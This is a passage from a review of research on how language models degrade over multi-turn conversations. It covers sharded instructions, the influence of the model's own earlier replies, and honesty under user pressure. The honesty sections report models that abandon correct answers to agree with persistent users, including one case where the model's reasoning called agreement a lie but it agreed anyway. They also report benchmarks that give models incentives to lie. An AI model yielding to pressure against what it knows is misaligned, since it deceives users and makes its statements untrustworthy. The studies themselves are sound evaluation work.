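Laban and colleagues also ran a version in which the last message is complete. After the final shard, the user tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong, lists all the shards and asks it to try again. On four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when given the same list in a new conversation. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4. About half of the loss therefore remained even when the final message contained everything the model needed. This remaining loss is an effect of the conversation history, which includes the user's remark that the earlier answers were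 wrong.

Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification raised its average only slightly, from 59.1 to 60.2.

Spreading a task over several turns does not by itself lower performance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German text into English about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when the user supplied it all at once. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas a new requirement can force a model to rewrite an entire program.

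*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that when a model relies on a search tool, rewording a question as shards changes which documents the tool retrieves, even if the shards preserve the question's meaning. The resulting loss in performance adds to the loss from the conversation itself.

### Simulated users and graders

A real person who asked about Andrew's pastries would probably object to the chocolate croissant. The simulated user rarely objects and moves on to the next fact. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the model treats this silence as approval of its guess. They consider guessing sensible for a model trained to be helpful, and they attribute the failure to communication between user and model rather than to the model's ability.

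They repeated four of the tasks with newer models, and scores still fell. GPT-5.2's average fell from 91% with complete instructions to 48.5% with shards, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. They then had another language model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, following a few general rules such as taking facts only from the user and ignoring the assistant's replies. This raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6% and DeepSeek's to 81.9%.

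The result supports part of their argument, since both models could solve many more tasks once the rewriting model had put the request together. But it undercuts their further claim that better models cannot close the gap because the conversation lacks the necessary information. The rewriting model worked from the same conversation, so most of that information must have been there. Liu and colleagues also kept the passive user, so their experiment does not show how much corrections from the user would help.

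More realistic simulated users can make the task harder. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write like the users in about 344,000 real chats. In coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o succeeded 74.6% of the time when an ordinary assistant model played the user, and 57.4% when the trained model did. Some of the difference may reflect requirements that the small model expressed badly, though real users also express requirements badly.

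Laban and colleagues call their experiment a "stress test" and expect the problem to be worse in real use, because their simulated users never give up and always supply every detail eventually. But their design also exaggerates the problem, because they kept only instructions that they could divide into at least three parts, divided them as finely as possible, and did not ask the simulated user to correct mistakes. The 39% figure is therefore not an estimate of how far average performance in real use falls below the single-turn score.

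The size of the fall also depends on how a team runs and grades the conversations. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, reused the sharded tasks with one of the same models, Llama-3.3-70B. It solved 77% of the database tasks, compared with 35% in the original test, and 83% of the maths problems, compared with 62%. Grading may explain part of the difference in maths. The original program accepted "for the 5 items, the price is $78" but rejected "the price is $78 for the 5 items", so Singh and colleagues had a language model review the rejected answers. They also ran the model at a temperature near zero. Neither change obviously accounts for the 42-point gap on database queries, so the original figures for that task need an independent check.

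### When users change their minds

In sharded conversations, the user adds facts but never withdraws any. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, a July 2026 Microsoft study that Laban also worked on, includes two other kinds of change. The user may revise a detail, such as moving a restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn, or switch to a related task, such as booking a table. The researchers construct each conversation backwards from a benchmark task, so that the user's last message always completes the original request.

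The table gives GPT 5.5's accuracy when each kind of change occurs twice:

| Conversation | School maths | Database queries | Document search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request in one message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two added details | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

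The samples are small, with 200 maths problems, 100 tasks each for databases and search, and 50 for software, so differences of a few points mean little. In the maths results, which are the clearest, adding or revising details barely lowered GPT 5.5's score, while switching tasks lowered it by over 11 points. This is weak evidence that newer models have learned to handle gradual requests, because these conversations had only three turns. On the more finely divided maths problems used by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2's score still fell from 94.5% to 69.6%.

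A control experiment separated the effect of the changes from that of the conversation's length. GPT 5.1 solved 87.0% of the maths problems after four turns with one change of each kind. It solved 87.5% when the researchers added three turns that only repeated earlier messages, and 82.0% when they added three further changes instead. Useless turns did lower the performance of some older models. Singh and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, and found that repeated messages and fillers such as "Hmm" lowered performance by about 3%, and related but irrelevant remarks by about 8%.

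Models fail partly because they lose track of the current request. When asked after each turn what the user now wanted, GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time in conversations with two added details and 82% of the time in those with two switches. Restating the current request in full at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries with two switches from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached when it received the whole request in one message. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *When Users Change Their Minds* that supplying the correct final request improved the results of eight models but did not restore single-turn performance. Outdated instructions can therefore interfere even when the model also has the current ones.

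GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from 98% to 82% on maths with all six changes, are a generation behind the leading models of late 2026. Their results show that the problem persisted after the models of 2025, but not how large it is in the newest models.

### Condensing the history and training for conversation

Some products already shorten long conversations by summarizing them, which might help if old text interferes. Singh and colleagues at Oracle built a system in which a language model condenses four exchanges at a time into one while the user keeps chatting. A simple rule blocks this when the conversation is so dense that the model might drop something important. In ten-turn conversations, the system cut the history by up to 72%.

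The effect of condensing the history on accuracy is less certain. Llama-3.3-70B's scores rose by between 1 and 6 points on the four pass-or-fail tasks from the sharding study, but the change across all ten datasets was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). The database score rose by 2.5 points even though the average history shrank only from 105 tokens to 104, so gains of that size may well be due to chance. The reason to condense is that it saves tokens with little loss of quality.

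The content of the shorter text matters more than its length. With GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary summary raised the average on sharded tasks from 53.6% to only 54.7%, and a memory system that retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5%. Rewriting the conversation as one complete request raised it to 73.9%. A summary can preserve the assistant's wrong guesses along with the user's requirements, whereas the rewriting rules required the model to leave out the guesses.

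Developers can also train the model itself. The Microsoft team trained Qwen3-4B on maths conversations with changing requests, using fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its accuracy in such conversations rose from 64% to 76%, while its accuracy on the same kind of problem in a single message rose from 94% to 95%. A single-turn test would therefore have missed almost all of the improvement.

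## The effect of the model's own earlier replies

Models score lower when a user reveals a task piece by piece, and some of the failures seem to begin with the model's own early guesses. The conversations alone cannot prove this, because by the last turn the input is longer and both the user and the model have said more. To separate these effects, researchers hold some of these factors fixed, change the rest, and have the model generate its last reply again. Each comparison in the table isolates the effect of the model's replies more narrowly than the one above it.

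| Comparison | User's messages | Model's earlier replies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction or one piece per turn | Differ | None or the model's own | Differs |
| Full history or the user's messages only | Same | Present or absent | Differs |
| Original replies or the word "Acknowledged" | Same | Original or neutral | Differs |
| Original replies or "Acknowledged" repeated to the same length | Same | Original or neutral | Same |
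| Right or wrong replies written by the experimenter | Same | Right or wrong | Same |

### Removing the replies

Şenol compared full conversation histories with the user's messages alone on 48 of the school maths problems that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. Every reply had to end with either a final answer or a statement that the model needed more information.

| Model | Solved with its own replies in the history | Solved with the user's messages only |
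|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant. Mistral-7B tended to write at the last turn that it needed more information, which had usually been the right reply at earlier turns. It answered when its history did not include those replies.

Huang and colleagues also found that performance partly recovered when they replaced the model's earlier replies with a placeholder on 103 of these problems. In some of the conversations that recovered, the model had originally built on a detail it invented several turns earlier, or carried faulty reasoning forward until it declared the problem impossible.

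Removing replies also shortens the input and moves the user's messages closer together. Şenol therefore treats the result as the net effect of keeping replies, which may not come entirely from the replies' content.

### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged"

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, by Jinnan Li and colleagues (September 2026), covers all six sharded tasks and includes newer models. When instructions were sharded instead of given whole, average scores fell by 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on whole instructions but was not the most robust to sharding.

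Five models are too few to establish a general rule, and the number of points a model can lose depends partly on its starting score. The losses differ by at most 8.7 points, so a model that led another of the five by more than that on average with whole instructions would still lead when the instructions were sharded.

The researchers then took 2,973 finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write its last reply again. The average score rose by 2.7 points (95% CI 1.3 to 4.1), from 55.0 to 57.7. The gain is about a seventh of the average loss from sharding.

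The average is small partly because large effects cancel out. Scores rose by 22.3 points on function calling (choosing software commands) and fell by 13.3 points on programming. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points across the six tasks, while the other four models gained. One possible explanation for the difference between tasks, which the study did not test, is that an unfinished program is a useful draft for the next version, while a wrong function call is more of a hindrance.

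On the tasks scored pass or fail, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. A product that hid all old replies from the model would thus raise the success rate on these tasks by about 6 percentage points, but it would also fail about one in seven of the tasks the model had solved with those replies visible.

### Separating content from length

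Replacing a long reply with "Acknowledged" removes its content and most of its length. To separate these effects, Jinnan Li and colleagues took 264 of the conversations and repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 points when the word appeared once. Restoring the length made almost no difference, so the gain must come from removing the content.

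The gain in this sample is larger than the 2.7 points in the full set, but its confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 11.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. The control rules out shortening as the main cause, but it uses hundreds of repetitions of one word, which is unlike any normal conversation, and a model might react differently to varied neutral text.

Length can still reduce performance in longer inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, coding and question answering. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could perfectly retrieve the relevant information. It also fell when that information came right before the question. The sharded conversations have only a few turns, with replies of at most 1,000 tokens, so they cannot show how much length would matter in a session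 that lasts all day.

### Editing one reply at a time

To find out whether each of a model's earlier replies helped or harmed, Jinnan Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse with the sharded instruction than with the whole one. They replaced a single earlier reply with "Acknowledged", sent the remaining user messages unchanged, and let the model write its later replies anew. Repeating this for every earlier reply gave 1,440 usable results.

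In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the final score. On pass-or-fail tasks, at least one edit turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of the edits helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% did harm. In about two thirds of the conversations that improved, more than one edit worked, so the failure often had no single turning point. A reply's recency hardly predicted whether replacing it would help.

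These percentages probably overstate the influence of individual replies. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, and each had about six chances to improve. They don't describe rerunning the later turns without an edit for comparison. If such a rerun succeeded 10% of the time by luck, the chance of at least one success in six independent reruns would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, nearly the rate they found on pass-or-fail tasks. Such luck is possible even at temperature 0, where Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o's results in sharded conversations still varied widely.

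For each of 60 conversations, the researchers ran the edit with the largest effect twice more. In 43 of the conversations, the edit had the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times. Many of the improvements are therefore probably real, but the share of failures due to a particular reply is uncertain.

### Models that see their own mistakes

A long task can fail even if the model never gets worse at it. If a model completes each step correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes $t$ steps without an error with probability $p^t$. Its success rate falls to $s$ after

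$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the success rate drops to 50% after 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models do worse than this formula predicts, because the accuracy of each step also falls as the task goes on.

The task was to keep a running sum. The model received a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn the user named one word, and the model added that word's number to the total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number, even if the previous total was already wrong. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors.

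To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers themselves and varied how many were wrong. They kept the user's messages and the length the same, so any difference had to come from the errors. After 99 correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. They call this self-conditioning, in which a model trained to continue text makes more errors when its history is full of them.

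Larger models stayed accurate over long histories unless the histories contained errors. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the researchers added mistakes to it.

Reasoning before each answer removed the problem in this task. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers had all been right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each calculation afresh. Telling models to check their previous totals was much less reliable, because the checks used up space and contained errors.

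A running sum is far simpler than most work people give models. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs from three benchmarks for agents (models that take actions over many steps). They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, but they caution that the correctness of a step in such tasks is often a matter of opinion.

Models' tendency to imitate their own earlier replies could explain both the growing errors and Mistral-7B's repeated requests for information. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that models are so good at learning from worked examples that they also treat their own previous replies as examples. This makes agents less likely to try something new.

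Models also tend to stick to an earlier answer when they can see it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when that answer was replaced with "xx". When the advice contained no information, it never changed a visible answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

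In an easier test, the researchers asked a model which of two numbers was even and sometimes presented a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed the answer it had actually given only 8.8% of the time. If it had just been copying the earlier answer, it would have kept both equally often. Seeing an earlier answer makes a model more likely to keep it, but a model can still reject one that is obviously wrong.

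### Old replies in real conversations

The fix that Sinha and colleagues found does not seem to extend to ordinary chats. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2, which reasons before answering, reply to 729 user messages from 150 real conversations. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag replies that wrongly reused earlier material. It flagged 14.3% of the replies, and 39.3% of the conversations contained at least one flagged reply.

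The most common problem was that the model followed an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. The model also carried over false facts and faulty code from previous turns. In one example, a user asked for code that used a statistical method called UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model copied a UMAP setting into the new code, which caused a bug.

The researchers then replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as passages from Wikipedia, and retested 96 flagged cases, none of which was flagged again. They conclude that the content of the old replies, not their length, causes the problem. But this result was almost certain in advance, since a model cannot carry over an error that is no longer in its history. The matched "Acknowledged" test is much better evidence because it compares scores on the task itself.

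Old replies are often useful too. When a user's message followed up on an earlier reply, the judge preferred the response written without old replies only about 30% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Qwen3-4B.

The result also depends on which model wrote the old replies. The main experiment used the replies from the original conversations, which came from GPT-4 and other commercial models. With these in the history, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did about as well as without them, or slightly better. When Huang and colleagues built the history from each model's own replies instead, both models did better with those replies left out. A tester who uses another model's conversations (an off-policy prefix) could therefore conclude that old replies are harmless or helpful when the tested model's own replies would have lowered its performance. The 14.3% rate for GPT-5.2 has the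 same weakness, because the reused material came from GPT-4 models.

### Accuracy over 100 turns

Şenol found a much larger loss in conversations of 100 turns. In each, the model had to keep track of something that changed, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Every message reported new events and asked one question, and a program calculated the correct answer. Questions might get harder as a conversation goes on, so Şenol first measured how difficult each type was for each model on its own and controlled the difficulty throughout.

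GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B all answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy also fell sharply in conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout. In the last 80 turns of those conversations, accuracy was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% when the model received a correct summary of the current state instead.

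This experiment does not show how much of the loss comes from the model's own replies. The summary removed them, but it also made the input much shorter and meant the model did not have to work out the current state over dozens of updates. Şenol did not run a version with only the user's messages, which would have helped separate these causes. The three models are well behind those of late 2026. Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, could not be used because it answered even the hardest questions too well in the preliminary test.

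Since a company usually doesn't know the correct answers to its users' questions, Şenol also looked for warning signs that need no answer key. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency (agreement among three answers to the same message) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence (absence of contradictions between steps of reasoning) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
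| Stability (similarity of wording among three replies) | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency rose between turns 6 and 15, while accuracy halved. If the history contains a wrong stock figure, a model can reason from it without contradicting itself and give the same wrong answer every time. None of the automatic alarms that Şenol built from these measures gave reliable early warning across the models. Agreement between repeated samples is therefore no evidence that a model's answers are still correct late in a long conversation.

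### When the model needs the earlier text

Models can do worse with less history. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight open models with between 7 and about 70 billion parameters. In their dialogues, a user describes what they want, such as a hotel, and the model turns the request into a database search. They blocked the model from reading the words in which the user had stated a detail, such as the price range, while it processed later parts of the conversation. Accuracy on that detail fell from 47–61%, depending on the model, to 20–24%. Blocking equally long stretches of other text changed it by less than 1 percentage point.

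Outdated details can also mislead a model, as in the tests where users changed their requests. When a user changes the price range from cheap to moderate, both words remain in the transcript. Dokme and Heck measured how much mentioning a value shifted the model towards it and away from the alternative. On average, a mention raised the log-odds of the value by 14.7 while it was current and still by 6.3 after the user had replaced it.

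In conversations where a model had wrongly searched for the old value, hiding the old mention corrected 17 of 28 errors for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Hiding random or unrelated text corrected only about one in ten. The conversation often contained the information needed for the right answer, but the model used the outdated value instead. Replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged" would not prevent such errors, because the outdated value is in the user's messages.

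### What replay leaves out

In a replay, the user's messages stay the same however much the model's replies change. Let $a$ be the original replies, $a'$ the edited ones, $u(a)$ the messages that a user sends in response to $a$, and $Y$ the score of the last reply. The replay estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a', u(a))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a, u(a))].$$

If the model had really given the edited replies, the user would have responded to those, and the change in the score would have been

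$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a', u(a'))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a, u(a))].$$

The replay leaves out the part of the effect that passes through the user, which is $\mathbb{E}[Y(a', u(a'))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a', u(a))]$.

Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks after making a wrong guess early in the conversation. A tester replaces the guess with a sensible question and replays the old user messages, and the rate rises to 70%. In a live conversation, users would answer the question, and the rate might rise to 85%. The replay would show only 10 points of that 25-point improvement.

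Replacing the model's earlier replies with a placeholder such as "Acknowledged" can make the conversation unrealistic, because few people would keep explaining a problem to a program that had given that answer six times in a row. Some of the user's recorded messages also stop making sense once the replies are changed. If the user wrote "Your fix causes a new error" and the tester has removed the fix, the complaint refers to nothing, and the resulting confusion lowers the model's score.

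Keeping the user's messages fixed is a more serious problem for some questions than for others. A company might show users the model's full replies but hide them from the model just before it answers the latest message. The user has already reacted to the original replies, so fixed messages are exactly right for estimating the effect on that one answer. They are less suitable for estimating the effect of editing one reply and letting the model regenerate all the later ones, because a real user would have read each new reply and might have responded differently.

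A simulated user could supply those reactions, but the result would then depend on the simulator. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found that language models playing users still behave partly like assistants. Most of the work was on Qwen 3.5 9B. Shifting the model's internal state towards the user's role made the simulated users more realistic, but it could also exaggerate their behaviour and blur the differences between them.

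## Honesty over the course of a conversation

A conversation can also lead a model to tell the user something false after first answering correctly. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user insisted to DeepSeek V4 Pro that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. The model explained that the sensors detect metal and was still saying so at turn 9, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user. In its reasoning at that turn, the model called agreement a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

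This reply is inaccurate, contradicts what the model's own reasoning indicates is true, and gives up a correct answer because the user objected. Honesty tests measure all three failures, often under the same name, although a reply can have one without the others. For example, a model that had never learned how the sensors work might make a sincere mistake and answer "by weight" straight away, without any pressure from the user.

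### Accuracy, consistency and steadfastness

Let $y$ be the true answer and $s_h$ the model's statement after history $h$. Let $b_h$ be the answer it gives to the same question when nothing pushes it towards a particular reply. A statement is accurate if $s_h = y$ and consistent if $s_h = b_h$. Steadfastness is the probability that a correct answer survives a message $d$ that disagrees without adding evidence:

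$$P(s_{h+d} = y \mid s_h = y).$$

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures consistency. It first gives the model a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact directly three times without that pressure, adding two indirect questions for yes/no facts. If the unpressured answers disagree with each other, the benchmark records that the model has no belief. Otherwise, it compares them with the pressured statement. It scores accuracy separately. One of its six categories, "doubling down", tests whether a model defends a falsehood it told earlier, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

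In a long conversation, the result of an honesty test can depend on where the tester obtains the model's belief $b_h$. Suppose a user correctly points out a mistake at turn 6 and the model accepts the correction. If the tester takes the belief from an empty conversation, the test will count the corrected answer as a lie.

### Invented details about a picture

The clearest test of how removing conversation history affects accuracy was done on models that answer questions about images. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o questions models about a picture, working from a list of the objects in it and how they relate. Some questions are about plausible things that are absent from the picture. Others contain a false assumption, such as what the man is using to eat the cake when there is no man.

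Five models (InternVL2-8B, InternVL2.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B) answered questions about pictures, either with the whole dialogue so far or with each question on its own. With the dialogue, the average hallucination score from an LLM judge rose by 11.7 points out of 100 (0.7 points on the judge's original scale of 0 to 6). The share of the picture's objects that the models mentioned fell by 5.7 percentage points, and the share of mentioned objects that were really there fell by 5.6.

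Without history, 21% to 25% of the objects mentioned after the opening turns were not in the picture. With history, the rate started near 26%, rose to between 30% and 32% within the first third of the conversation and then stayed at around 30%.

Yijiang Li and colleagues attribute the increase to models repeating and extending their own earlier claims. That is plausible, but the ablation removes both the user's questions and the model's replies, so it cannot separate their effects the way the "Acknowledged" replacement does for text. Follow-up questions can also lose their meaning when sent alone. The five models are small and well behind those of late 2026.

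### How many turns a correct answer survives

Most multi-turn work on honesty concerns sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 scripted five-turn conversations, and ran it on 17 models. Their main measure, Turn of Flip, is roughly the number of turns a model holds the expected position. In the debate part, the tester assigns the model a side and the user sends the same message four times, saying only that they disagree and asking for the model's thoughts.

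GPT-4o held its position for 4.67 turns on average in debates, but only 1.23 on questions that contain an implicit stereotype. The much smaller Gemma-2-9B averaged 3.25 and 2.36 turns, so which model lasts longer depends on the subject. A score near 1 on the stereotype questions is ambiguous, because the model may never have detected the stereotype and so had no position to give up.

*SPINE* handles this by recording whether the model states the correct position at turn 1. After that, a second model plays a user who is mistaken, never gives in and must bring a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. A model collapses when it asserts the false claim in its own voice, without conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies and agreed with a human annotator on 88% of a sample of 100. These are the cumulative results on 100 questions with a false assumption:

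| Model | Wrong at turn 1 | Collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |

The later columns include the questions that the model got wrong at turn 1. The models held out better on 100 questions that assume a stereotype, collapsing on between 20% and 62% of them by turn 25. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches them to defend ordinary facts.

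A collapse ends the conversation, so these rates can only rise with length, even if the pressure never becomes more effective. The share of surviving answers lost in each block of turns is more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 34% of its surviving answers from turn 6 to turn 10, 21% of the remainder by turn 15, and about 7% in each of the last two blocks. It probably lost its weakest answers first, and later turns mainly gave the user more attempts at the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro did become easier to sway at first, losing 48% of its initially correct answers by turn 5 and 86% of the survivors by turn 10.

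The results depend on the simulated user as much as on the number of turns. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed on 50% of the questions against the full simulated user, 33% when that user had only four tactics, and 20% with the fixed scripts from SYCON-Bench. A weaker position followed 44.3% of the turns that used emotional appeals, 21.6% of those that used plain disagreement, and 20.0% of those that used faulty logic. This comparison is confounded because the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model was already wavering. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and a model might recognise such persistence as a test.

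*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses newer models and shorter, more ordinary conversations, with five user messages and five replies. A simulated user asks for help with a complaint, a decision or a piece of work and presses for a favourable answer. Eight models were tested on 390 such scenarios, including Claude Fable 5.1. The share of scenarios with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. About two thirds of the failures were mild.

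Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed nearly all of them. A high share is expected, because an even spread across the five replies would put 80% after the first, and the scenarios are designed to build up pressure. The failure rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because the researchers wrote each scenario twice and kept the version that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, if there was one.

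Changing the system prompt affected the results more than changing the model. A prompt to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, the same prompt raised the share of Gemini's replies that ignored or distorted what the user had shared about their feelings from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt to combine accuracy with proportionate warmth avoided this increase, though Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it against their own grading rules.

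### Conceding against its own reasoning

When a model collapses, it may have changed the answer it reaches in its reasoning or only the answer it states. Tang and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to read the models' visible reasoning at the moment of collapse. On false assumptions, the correct fact still appeared in the reasoning in 83% of collapses for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. On stereotypes, the figures were 87% for Gemini, 84% for DeepSeek and 65% for Claude. They conclude that the models knowingly yield to please the user.

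The traffic-light case supports this reading, but the percentages are weaker evidence. A correct fact can appear in the reasoning because the model is restating the position it is about to abandon. The count also includes questions the model got wrong from the start, which may make genuine concessions look rarer than they were.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested more directly whether models defer to users in order to please them. Two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) answered multiple-choice questions that came with a user's wrong suggestion. In one version, the prompt said that the user would see the answer and could respond. In the other, it said that only an independent grader of factual accuracy would see the answer. The suggestion shifted the answers by a similar amount in both versions,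 so trying to please that user doesn't fully explain the shift. The experiment involved a single claim, and the result may well be different over 25 turns of argument.

### Repetition and new evidence

A model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score for steadfastness, but it would also reject valid corrections. *FIGS* therefore has separate rules for resisting pressure and for accepting evidence. The two conversations below are based on its example of a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. They are identical up to the user's last message.

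| | Repetition | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier exchange | The user calls the delay deliberate. The model replies that a missed deadline does not prove intent. | The same |
| User's next message | "I need you to take my side." | A verified message in which the colleague admits holding back work to make the team miss the deadline |
| Justified reply | Intent is still unproven, though the frustration is understandable. | The delay was deliberate. |
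| Unjustified reply | The delay was deliberate. | Intent is still unproven. |

A benchmark that counts every change of answer as a failure would mark the justified reply on the right as sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct, and use Bayes' rule as an ideal standard:

$$\frac{P(A \mid e)}{P(B \mid e)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(e \mid A)}{P(e \mid B)}.$$

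Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, and a user who is right about such things 60% of the time says B. The odds on A should fall from 9 to 9 × 0.4/0.6 = 6, a probability of 86%. If the user says B again, nothing should change, because someone who has just said B will repeat it whether or not it is true. A model that treated every repetition as independent evidence would multiply the odds by two thirds each time and switch to B the sixth time the user said it. A reference work that supports B and is right 98% of the time would justify switching at once, because it lowers the probability of A to about 16%.

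The four models that Shapira and colleagues tested did distinguish between sources. They followed a claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. When a user and a more reliable source backed different wrong answers, they mostly followed the source. But models that adopt fewer of a user's suggestions also tend to adopt fewer from other sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 78% of cases and a credible source's in 98%, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 21% and 27%. A test that measured only sycophancy would rate Opus 5 far better than Sonnet 5, even though Opus 5 did not adopt the credible source's suggestion nearly three quarters of the time.

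*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave up right answers under pressure and how often they corrected wrong ones when given evidence, both in the second turn of a conversation. If the first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1% and corrected 53.7%. When the same note was presented as the user's opinion, all four models tested corrected fewer mistakes.

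Training a model to resist pressure can make it less responsive to evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, such training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of yielding to pressure by 32.9 points, but it also lowered its rate of justified correction by 53.7 points. Training on both goals together reduced this conflict but did not remove it. *FIGS* did not find this problem, since none of its eight models ever failed the rule on accepting evidence, even when told to put accuracy first. The results may differ because the colleague's confession in *FIGS* contradicts nothing the models learned in training, whereas a reference note in the fact-checking dataset may contradict a fact the model has stored.

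### Earlier chats and stored profiles

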